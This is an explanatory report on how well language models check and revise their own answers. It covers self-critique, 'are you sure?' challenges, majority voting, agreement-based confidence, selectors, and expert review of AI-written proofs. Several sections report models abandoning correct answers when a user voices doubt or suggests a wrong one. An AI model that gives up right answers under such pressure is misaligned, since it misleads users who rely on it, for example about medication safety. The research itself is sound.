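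Revision made results worse in many of the 29-model study's tests. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage of text, it lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models. The researchers then gave 11 models five versions of the instruction to revise, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and the additional changes that came from pushing models to change their answers introduced more errors than they corrected.

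A system could instead predict which answers revision will improve. The same study trained small classifiers to do this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those the classifier selected raised it to 86%. On a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer would have raised another model's accuracy from 56% to 84%, but selective revision with its classifier produced none of that gain. The researchers call these results exploratory because they couldn't confirm for every model that the classifier had been scored on questions it hadn't been trained on. Someone also has to supply marked answers to train the classifier.

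Very small models may be unable to write a useful critique even when they are shown the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. After a wrong answer, they showed the model its own reasoning and the right answer, and asked it to write a hint that didn't give the answer away. The model then tried the question again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so they could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and they would presumably do worse if they had to write hints without seeing the right answer. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, often because the model had begun to repeat itself or make up additional parts of the problem.

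### Models that already check themselves

Reasoning models check their work before they reply, so a user who asks for a check is asking for a second one. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the first kind of check directly. They had a model start solving a maths problem, used another model to insert an error into the partial solution, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and let the first model continue as if it had written the error itself.

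On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 96% of the time with no planted error and 89% of the time when the opening it continued contained one. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no special training in reasoning, fell from 96% to 43%, and the smallest model fell from 88% to 11%. QwQ 32B, an early reasoning model, scored 66% when it had written the opening itself, but only 24% when another model had written it. Its tendency to check seems to have depended on the style of the text it was continuing.

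Many of the planted errors contradict something in the question, so a careful reader could catch them by rereading it. In one example, Llama computes overtime at 1.5 times normal pay, then corrects the rate to the 1.2 given in the problem. An error that comes from a missing fact doesn't contradict the question, so rereading wouldn't reveal it.

A second check may add little if the model has already caught the mistakes it can catch. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten things a good answer should contain, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 31% and gained 1.8 points from five turns of revising without guidance, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. The commercial reasoning models ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to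 a gain of 2.6, although some made real progress on law questions.

The models improved much more when they were told which checklist items they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% by the fifth turn, a gain of almost 80 points. But the person giving that feedback has to know what a good answer contains, and the woman asking about her knee doesn't know that lithium matters.

Further checking can also lower accuracy. *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani et al., 2026) applied several published methods to reasoning models on five sets of puzzles and competition maths problems. One round of Self-Refine lowered average accuracy from 73% to 70% for OpenAI's o3-mini, and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. The largest drops were in the Game of 24, where DeepSeek-R1 fell from 85% to 52%. The player in that game combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check a solution with simple arithmetic,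 so ease of verification doesn't by itself stop a model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

Rahmani and colleagues got better results by asking the model to restate the problem in general terms, with its variables and constraints, and then solve it again. This raised o3-mini's score to 78% and DeepSeek-R1's to 72%. Some of the maths sets have only 30 questions, so a few of the gains are only one or two problems. The method also looks more like a new attempt with better instructions than a review of the old answer.

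The models in these tests are older than the best ones available in late 2026. Those newer models may find faults that the older ones missed but also start with more correct answers that they could change to wrong ones.

### Asking "are you sure?"

Most people ask "are you sure?" instead of writing a critique prompt. The question invites the model to revise its answer, but it also hints that the user has doubts. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. After each first answer, they replied "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, "You are wrong!" They used both replies whether or not the first answer was correct.

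| Model | Right at first, of 200 | Right after "Are you sure?" | Repaired / spoiled | Right after "You are wrong!" | Repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 7 / 2 | 166 | 11 / 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 10 / 9 | 49 | 11 / 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 6 / 72 | 114 | 11 / 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 12 / 6 | 77 | 18 / 14 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its correct answers when asked if it was sure, but kept most of them when told flatly that it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. The two models had almost the same initial score, so their first answers did not predict this difference.

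Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that models' answers were more stable. They challenged nine reasoning models eight times in a row on multiple-choice factual questions that each model had first answered correctly. The challenges included "Are you sure?", an appeal to what most people think, and a claim to be an expert. GPT-5.2 kept its right answer through all eight rounds on 500 of 576 questions, or 87%. Claude 4.5 did so on 317 of 664, or 48%, and DeepSeek-R1 on 60%. Most of the other models did much better, and eight of the nine were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning.

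GPT-5.2 seems to give up its answers easily in one study but mostly keeps them in the other. The studies asked different kinds of questions, and a model may hold to a recalled fact more firmly than to the result of a long calculation. The models may also have done different amounts of reasoning before they replied. Neither study shows which explanation is right. Together they suggest that users shouldn't assume a model that keeps its answers on one kind of question will do so on another.

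For every model, suggesting a particular wrong answer was one of the most effective challenges that Li and colleagues tried. A non-expert can easily do this by mistake, for example by seeking reassurance with "Isn't ibuprofen fine if I take it with food?" when the right answer is no. The models often returned to the right answer a few rounds after abandoning it, so what the user ends up believing could depend on when she stops asking.

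### Revision with search or code

A model that can run a program or search the web while it revises may get information it didn't have when it wrote the first answer. If its program crashes, the error message points to a fault. If it finds a web page describing how lithium and ibuprofen interact, it no longer has to rely on its training for that information.

Tie and colleagues tested one method, Reflexion, with and without such tools. Without tools, it lowered average accuracy by 11 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 19 points on GSM8K. With tools, it raised accuracy by 7 and 3 points, respectively. Reflexion was designed for use with tools, and Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models got stuck on wrong answers without them. The gap may therefore exaggerate how much tools help other methods.

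They also measured repair and spoiling rates for two methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over three difficult tests. In the first method, the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, which repaired 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. In the second method, it looked for outside evidence and edited the answer to fit, which repaired 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. By the earlier formula, revision would stop helping at a starting accuracy of about 84% with the first method and 91% with the second.

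Tools don't guarantee an improvement. CRITIC, a method that uses them, scored 9 points below the baseline on GSM8K. Tie and colleagues attributed 22% of the failed corrections they sorted to outdated or incorrect evidence that the model had retrieved. Kamoi and colleagues point out that if a model could have searched before its first answer, a fair test should let it. Otherwise the gain may come from the search alone.

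If the chatbot searches and links to the page it used, the woman with the sore knee can open the page and see whether it mentions lithium. None of these scores include that benefit.

### What a changed answer tells the user

All these experiments measure the average accuracy of the final answers. None tested whether users could tell an answer that revision had corrected from one it had made wrong. The counts still allow some estimates of what a user could infer from seeing both the original and revised answers.

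When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed 72 answers from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. A user who saw one of these changes would usually have done better to keep the first answer. Gemini 3 Pro changed seven answers from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, so the user would usually have done better to accept the new one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, the split was nearly even, at 17 to 15. Each model may also have changed some answers from one wrong option to another, which makes a new answer less trustworthy. A user can't tell from the change alone which answer to trust, and would need to know how the model behaves on that kind of question.

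An answer that the model repeats when challenged is only slightly more likely to be right. Gemini 3 Pro kept 167 of its right answers, and 24 of its wrong ones stayed wrong. If all 24 were unchanged, a repeated answer had an 87% chance of being right, compared with 84.5% before the challenge.

She could instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Saadat and Nemzer also did this, using a scale from 1 to 100. They added the stated confidence to a model's score when its answer was right and subtracted it when the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13,795 points, and Saadat and Nemzer describe it as well calibrated. But a model with the same 169 right answers that claimed 100% confidence every time would have scored 13,800. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lower totals, but both scored more than they would have by always claiming 100% confidence, so their confidence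 must have been lower on average when they were wrong than when they were right. They were also the two models that gave up most of their right answers under one challenge or the other.

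## Benchmark tests of majority voting and of picking the best attempt

Asking a model "are you sure?" may lead it to abandon a right answer. Majority voting avoids this because the model answers the original question separately in each run, with no other answers or hint of doubt in the prompt. A system can then return the most common answer, show the user how many runs agreed, or try to pick the best attempt.

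### Accuracy after a vote

Self-consistency produced large gains when Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a vote over 40 runs raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. PaLM got 43.5% of the problems wrong on a single run, so voting had many mistakes to remove.

Newer models make fewer errors for voting to correct. Althoubi ran eight models eight times each on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. Voting added 1.1 percentage points for the four models that reasoned at length before answering and 3.5 points for the four that didn't. The reasoning models gained less because they were already right about 95% of the time. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors.

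Voting adds even less when a model has to look things up. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Aman Mehta (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B answer 200 HotpotQA questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, ten times per question. Voting over three runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points. Mehta attributes the small gains to wrong early searches, which can commit a model to a wrong line of inquiry and which the model tends to repeat in each run.

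One test of frontier models found bigger changes in both directions, but its starting scores look too low. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), Deep Mehta reports that a vote over five runs raised GPT-5.2 from 78% to 90% on 100 GSM8K problems and lowered Claude Opus 4.5 from 78% to 74.3%. In the tests by Tie and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, scored about 82% on GSM8K. Mehta's test cut replies off at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) and, if it found no clearly marked answer, took the last number in the reply. It may therefore have marked some correct answers as wrong.

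Majority voting can also raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on many questions. Utkarsh Bahuguna, in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models 64 times on each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B. But the vote was less likely to be right than a single run on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

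Majority voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Suppose the right answer to three questions comes up in 10%, 10% and 60% of runs, and one wrong answer dominates on the first two. Someone who asks each question once will be right 27% of the time on average. A majority vote over many runs will almost always be right on the third question and almost never on the other two, for an average of 33%. Voting lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points on each of the first two questions but raises it by about 40 on the third.

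The woman with the sore knee can't tell which kind of question hers is, so the average is the fairer measure of what voting would do for her. The losses still matter, because voting hides disagreement that could warn her. If the model gives the right answer in 10% of runs, she might see conflicting answers after asking a few times and call a pharmacist. If a system votes each time she asks and shows her only the winning answer, she will probably keep seeing the same wrong one.

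Bahuguna's figures may not carry over to stronger models. Neither of the two models he tested had special training in reasoning. He tried to add three that did, but one wasn't available through the service he used, and the other two often reached their output limit before answering. Llama's single-run score was also barely above chance, and GPQA's wrong options are meant to be tempting.

A larger model shows a similar split when it judges work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-120B could tell if coding agents' work met individual requirements. The model was usually right on 80.2% of the requirements, and on those a majority vote over seven runs was right 99.6% of the time. On the rest, voting lowered accuracy from 10.5% for a single run to 2.4%.

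### Agreement as a reason to trust an answer

The vote count could still tell a user when to trust an answer, as Wang and colleagues suggested. For longer answers that a program can't simply count, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect made-up answers. A system runs the model several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes

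semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of runs in each group. If ten replies about ibuprofen all mean "ask first", the entropy is zero. A split of seven to three gives 0.61, and an even spread over five different meanings gives 1.61. A high value warns that the model may be guessing.

Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues that tested this with fifteen runs per question. They scored semantic entropy by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less certain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.88 for wrong answers that varied between runs and 0.46 for wrong answers that were the same in all fifteen.

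Under some conditions, though, a user could treat the level of agreement as roughly the chance that the common answer is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call a model calibrated if the common answer is right about 70% of the time on questions where 70% of its runs agree in meaning, and likewise at other levels. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models tuned as assistants were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step.

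Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration by how base models learn. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, and training should find such a simple improvement. This works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. It usually can for the capital of France, but not for a problem it still has to work through. Reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers, doesn't push the model to match its probabilities to the text in this way. The researchers proved part of this argument and supported the rest with experiments. Most people can't count on this calibration, because they use chatbots that have been tuned as assistants and often reason before answering.

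In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

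Some of that agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. Ding reran 48 of the questions with the options in different orders, and GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of them. A model that keeps choosing option C wherever the right answer is will look certain if the question is repeated unchanged, so changing the order of the options would be a better test.

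Ding also tried three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten runs each. Claude Opus 4.7 showed high agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are less certain than those for GPT-4.1. The sample is small, and Sonnet's vote was right only 63% of the time, although its first answers were right on 76% of the full GPQA Diamond set in Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's test. Ding also suspects that the answer key is wrong on a few questions.

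Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance exam questions and calculations from company tables. They changed each question, for example by rephrasing it, translating it or reordering its options, and compared the answers. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Most right answers were consistent too, and 94.2% of all high-consistency answers were right, compared with 91.3% of answers overall.

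The table compares these results. "High agreement" means at least 75% of 64 runs for Bahuguna, at least 80% of 50 runs for Ding, all three runs for Mehta, and a score of at least 0.8 on the finance questions. The last column uses the odds rule from the earlier calculations to show how many times as often high agreement appeared with right answers as with wrong ones.

| Model and test | Source | Right overall | Share with high agreement | Right when agreement was high | Ratio |
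|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GPQA | Bahuguna | 31.3% | 18% | 28.6% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | Bahuguna | 36.9% | 30% | 52.5% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | Ding | 48% | 77% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning, GPQA | Ding | 58% | 59% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, HotpotQA | Aman Mehta | 72.3% | 65% | 73.4% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, HotpotQA | Aman Mehta | 80.1% | 55% | 88.1% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HotpotQA | Aman Mehta | 82.2% | 62% | 87.8% | 1.6 |
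| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | Zhang and colleagues | 91.3% | 90% | 94.2% | 1.5 |

Raising trust in an answer from 70% to 90% takes a ratio of about four, and all of these are below two. Answers with high agreement were right 94% of the time on the finance questions and 29% of the time for Llama on GPQA, but most of that gap was already present in overall accuracy. A person who sees that all the runs agree therefore still needs to know how often the model is right on questions like hers.

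Agreement also becomes less informative when a model's attempts agree on nearly every question. GPT-4.1 had high agreement on far more GPQA questions than GPT-4.1 mini, but its votes were right less often.

Disagreement can be a more useful signal than agreement. On the finance questions, 34% of the low-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the high-consistency ones. In Mehta's test, a system that answered only when three GPT-5 runs agreed would have been right on 88% of the questions it answered, but it would have declined 45% of all the questions. GPT-5's vote was right on about 70% of the declined questions, so a user who treated every disagreement as an error would have rejected many good answers. Agreement was still a better guide than the model's stated confidence. On the scale where 0.5 is chance, agreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 for the three models Mehta compared, and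 stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55.

### Where wrong agreement comes from

The earlier calculations treated repeated runs on one question as tosses of a biased coin that may favour a wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers this assumption explains. For each question, they used some sets of runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent runs at those rates and compared them with the real sets in which a wrong answer had won the vote.

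The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of GPT-4.1's wrong agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For five models with downloadable weights, it reproduced nearly all the wrong agreement on both tests. Differences between sets of runs could account for the rest of GPT-4.1's wrong agreement, since its data came from Ding's study, in which participants wrote their own prompts. The five downloadable models were all run with one fixed procedure, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure.

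If a model's errors arise mainly because it favours a wrong answer, running it more times won't help. A second model might favour a different answer, but often it doesn't. On the finance questions, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors. If their errors had been independent, we would have expected about 45 shared errors of any kind.

A vote could also give more weight to the runs in which the model seems more certain. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. Weighting changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases. A possible reason is that the minority runs in Bahuguna's data looked just as certain as the majority, so certainty couldn't be used to tell which side was right. When a Qwen run disagreed with the majority, the model typically still gave its chosen option odds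 of hundreds of millions to one over the next.

### Accepting some answers and passing on the rest

An imperfect confidence signal can still be useful if uncertain cases go to a better judge. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a cheap commercial service that chooses between given options and returns a probability for each. These probabilities differ from agreement between runs, but a system can use them in the same way. JEV compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. If the probability for its choice fell below a threshold, the pair went to GPT-6, a slower and much more expensive judge.

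On 1,610 pairs, the system passed 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. In a live test on two new sets of pairs, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The system passed 74% of those pairs to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy.

JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong response was more elaborately written, which is when a non-expert most needs a warning. Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with about 100 marked examples of the same kind of work. For the lithium question, a pharmacist could replace GPT-6, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold using medical questions with known answers.

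### Right answers that nobody picks

Repeated-sampling studies draw a curve of coverage against the number of attempts. If a model gets a particular question right with probability p on each run, then

coverage after k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model gets a question right in one run out of ten on average, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one right answer, and 100 runs are almost certain to produce one. If it gets the question right in one run out of 1,000, the chance is 1% after ten runs, about 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. In a benchmark with both kinds of question, the harder ones begin to add to the total as the gains from the easier ones level off, so the share of questions with at least one right answer can keep rising over thousands of attempts, as in studies like *Large Language Monkeys* (2024).

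Coverage can also come from using many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models without internet access 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The table adds two comparisons calculated from their figures: the average single model, and 15 people who each pick an option at random.

| Method | Questions right, of 305 | Share |
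|---|---|---|
| At least one of 15 random guesses is right | 301 | 98.7% |
| At least one of the 15 models is right | 300 | 98.4% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 276 | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of the 15 models | 257 | 84.3% |
| Average single model | 227 | 74.6% |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers but that no unsupervised rule for combining their answers recovers that knowledge. The 98.4% coverage in the first row of the table is very weak evidence that the models know the answers, because random guessing with four options and 15 tries would cover as many questions. The same problem affects any coverage figure from a multiple-choice test with many attempts.

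If 15 models with this average accuracy had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote did much worse because the models shared their mistakes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some questions were unfair because they depended on a document the models hadn't received or on a recent ruling, and one contained an error, but there were too few of these to explain the result.

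Whether the vote helps depends on what the user would otherwise do. The vote scored higher than 11 of the 15 models, and someone who picked a model at random would gain about 10 points on average by using the vote instead. Someone who already used Gemini 3.1 Pro would lose 6 points. A non-expert who can't tell which model is right on her question can still look up which one did best on a published test. The ranking was fairly stable across areas of law, so choosing the top-ranked model would have served her well on most of these questions.

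But people with a legal problem rarely have four options to choose from. The benchmark also included 737 questions requiring written answers. Manrique and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched an expert's, and no model averaged more than 0.45. In a closer check of 350 of these questions, only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct. Models whose answers stuck most closely to the question tended to be less accurate, so a reply that seems to address a person's problem directly may still be wrong.

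### Learning to pick the right attempt

A selector that also uses the reasoning behind the answers might do better than a vote, but only if one of the attempts is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) ran each of three reasoning models 16 times per question on 150 competition maths questions. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one run was right 87.7% of the time, leaving a selection gap of 9.3 points. The answers are numbers or expressions, so lucky guesses should matter much less than in the Colombian test. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the attempts only 43% of the time, so even a perfect selector would have failed on the other 57%.

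They then tried to correct the vote with eight further attempts, replacing its answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model almost never changed the result. Having the model write programs to compute the answer worked better, although a program that runs can still solve the wrong problem. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. With a threshold of five, it corrected 2.8 per 100 and made 0.7 wrong.

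Ma and Zhang also used a stronger model to correct a weaker one's vote. This help made the weakest of the three models more accurate at some thresholds, but a vote over the stronger model's eight answers alone was always more accurate than combining the two models.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector trained for debates between three models from different companies. The models split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the lone dissenter was right in 175 of those cases, or about a quarter. The majority vote was right 74.3% of the time. Siding with the dissenter whenever it was right would have raised this to 84.3%.

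The selector is a small classifier that uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter kept to its answer and whether it brought in new arguments. Eight of them come from GPT-4o's assessment of the reasoning. Of the reversed votes that changed whether the final answer was right, 81.2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy fell when a language model instead read the debates and decided whether to overturn the vote.

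He and his colleagues trained the classifier on questions with an answer key. They also used the key to choose how readily the classifier should overturn the vote on each benchmark. The same settings might do worse on a new kind of question.

A checker can also do harm if it is weakest where the vote is close. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, had GPT-4o mini solve maths problems seven times each, then replaced one of the seven votes with a verdict from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model. The test was diagnostic and used the answer key to mark each vote as right or wrong. Replacing one vote can matter only when a single vote decides the outcome, which happened in 59 of 570 cases. In this test, however, the replacement raised accuracy by 24.2 points in those cases, or about 2.5 points overall.

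With the roles reversed, the weaker model's verdict lowered accuracy by 11.2 points in the close cases. This drop nearly disappeared when Shu counted the actual answers, as an ordinary vote does.

Running GPT-4o mini more times was no substitute for using the stronger checker, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A majority vote of 17 runs was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a single run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone was right about 86% of the time, so a user with access to both models would have done much better to give it the problem directly.

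## Mathematics: AI-written proofs sorted by experts or by computer

Unlike a benchmark question, a proof of an open mathematical problem has no answer key, so someone has to read it or a computer has to check it step by step. Since late 2025, several groups have published how many AI-written proofs they started with and how many passed inspection. We can use those counts to work out how far an outsider who can't follow the proofs could have relied on the AI system's own approval.

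These are case records, not controlled trials. The groups chose the problems, often judged systems they had built themselves, and mostly graded only the proofs that a system had put forward. The records can therefore show how often those proofs were right on one list of problems, but not how many good proofs a system discarded. A success rate on one list also may not hold on another.

### 700 open problems

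Aletheia is a system that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. It writes a proof in ordinary mathematical English, checks it with an AI verifier that also works in English, and revises it. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on 700 Erdős problems marked as open, and it returned 212 responses that its verifier rated as potentially correct.

Mathematicians, most of them from other fields, quickly cut the 212 responses to 27. Specialists then examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.

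| Stage or final verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Questions given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Responses that passed its own verifier | 212 |
| Responses left after the quick human sorting | 27 |
| Of the 212: fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Of the 212: technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Of the 212: correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Of the 212: too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

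The 50 responses in the middle contain valid proofs, but not of the intended problems. Erdős or the website had left a condition out of some problem statements, which made them too easy. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia, which had not been given the website's conventions, used the unintended one. On problem 75, it correctly solved a fairly hard question that the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

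Even the 13 good answers needed more sorting. Five pointed to solutions already in print, and four were proofs that Aletheia had found independently but someone else had found earlier. The other four seemed to be new, down from nine at an earlier stage of the review. Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature and working out what each question meant took longer than checking the proofs.

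The experts didn't always agree about correctness either. Five mathematicians graded the first proof of problem 1051, which relied at one point on "standard comparison theorems" without spelling them out. Four thought that was acceptable and one marked the proof wrong. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a proof from a different run.

### The same filter, for an outsider and for an expert

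An outsider who knew only that a response had passed Aletheia's own check would have had a 31.5% chance of having a valid proof, since 63 of the 200 responses with a clear verdict were technically correct. The chance that the response answered the question Erdős meant was 6.5%. Counting all 12 ambiguous responses as successes would raise these figures only to 35% and 12%.

The check may still have been fairly good. If Aletheia had no right answer to any of the other 488 questions, then 63 of its 688 gradable attempts were valid, or 9%, compared with 31.5% of those that passed the check. Passing therefore multiplied the odds of being valid by about 4.6, more than any of the agreement signals did in the voting tests. For the outsider, an answer that passed was still probably wrong because so few were right to begin with, as in the earlier calculation for hard questions. Nobody graded the 488,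 and if some were right, the check improved the odds by less than this.

The filter let the experts find the 13 good responses by reading 212 instead of up to 700, or about 16 for each good response instead of up to about 54. Feng and colleagues say their team could not have evaluated the model's output on every problem.

The quick human sorting helped even more. If all 13 good answers were among the 27 that reached the specialists, the sorting raised the share of good answers from 6.5% to 48%. But most of the "flawed" verdicts probably rest on these quick judgments, so the sorters may have thrown out a few good proofs.

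### First Proof and the October 2026 manuscripts

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched a challenge called First Proof, releasing ten lemmas (smaller results used in larger proofs) from their own current research. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that expert reviewers judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model to be correct. A majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions.

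For some problems, OpenAI submitted the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment", so the score partly reflects having several attempts and an informed person to choose among them. OpenAI also used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, experts later rejected one proof that had at first seemed correct. About half of the ten proofs were correct, but an outsider reading them on the day they came out would have had no way to tell which.

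Eight months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a far larger set of proofs, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average. An expert might still need days or weeks to check one manuscript.

Readers had more reason to trust some of the released results than others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For the rest, readers had to rely on human review or on the model. OpenAI warned that these results might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

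OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. Other results in the release were linked in the same way. One paper settles Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, the question of whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. When proofs build on each other like this, their errors aren't independent, and a reader who trusts one paper is also trusting the papers it relies on.

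By then OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs, and Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal for mathematics at the frontier. With the three withdrawals, that makes 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This counts only errors that people had found and reported in four days, so it can't be compared with Aletheia's 137 flawed responses out of 200, because graders checked that whole set.

### One agent to propose errors, another to test them

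The best evidence that AI checking has improved comes from the OSVerify system, because its developers compared it with simpler methods on the same proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that finding a mistake in a long proof is harder than judging whether a given step is wrong. Saunders and colleagues made a similar assumption about people reading critiques.

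OSVerify divides the work between two agents:

1. The proposer reads the whole proof and lists possible errors. It then splits the proof in two, splits each half again, and searches every part separately with the full proof still in view.
2. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to sink the proof. It makes this judgment 16 times for each error.
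3. The system gives the proof the score of its worst proposed error, which is the share of the 16 judgments that called the error serious. It rejects the proof if that share reaches a set threshold.

Nie and colleagues tested the central idea by having the same model judge whole proofs and then individual proposed errors. It scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on the proposed errors, where 0.5 is chance.

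They then measured how many wrong proofs each method caught while wrongly flagging at most 5% of correct ones. They chose this limit because correct proofs of hard problems are rare, and an expert will read whatever passes. The single judge reads the proof once and accepts or rejects it, and the vote uses 16 such judgments. Putnam100 comes from an undergraduate competition, Hard2Verify contains AI-written proofs that mathematicians marked step by step, and FirstProof-Eval uses the problems from First Proof.

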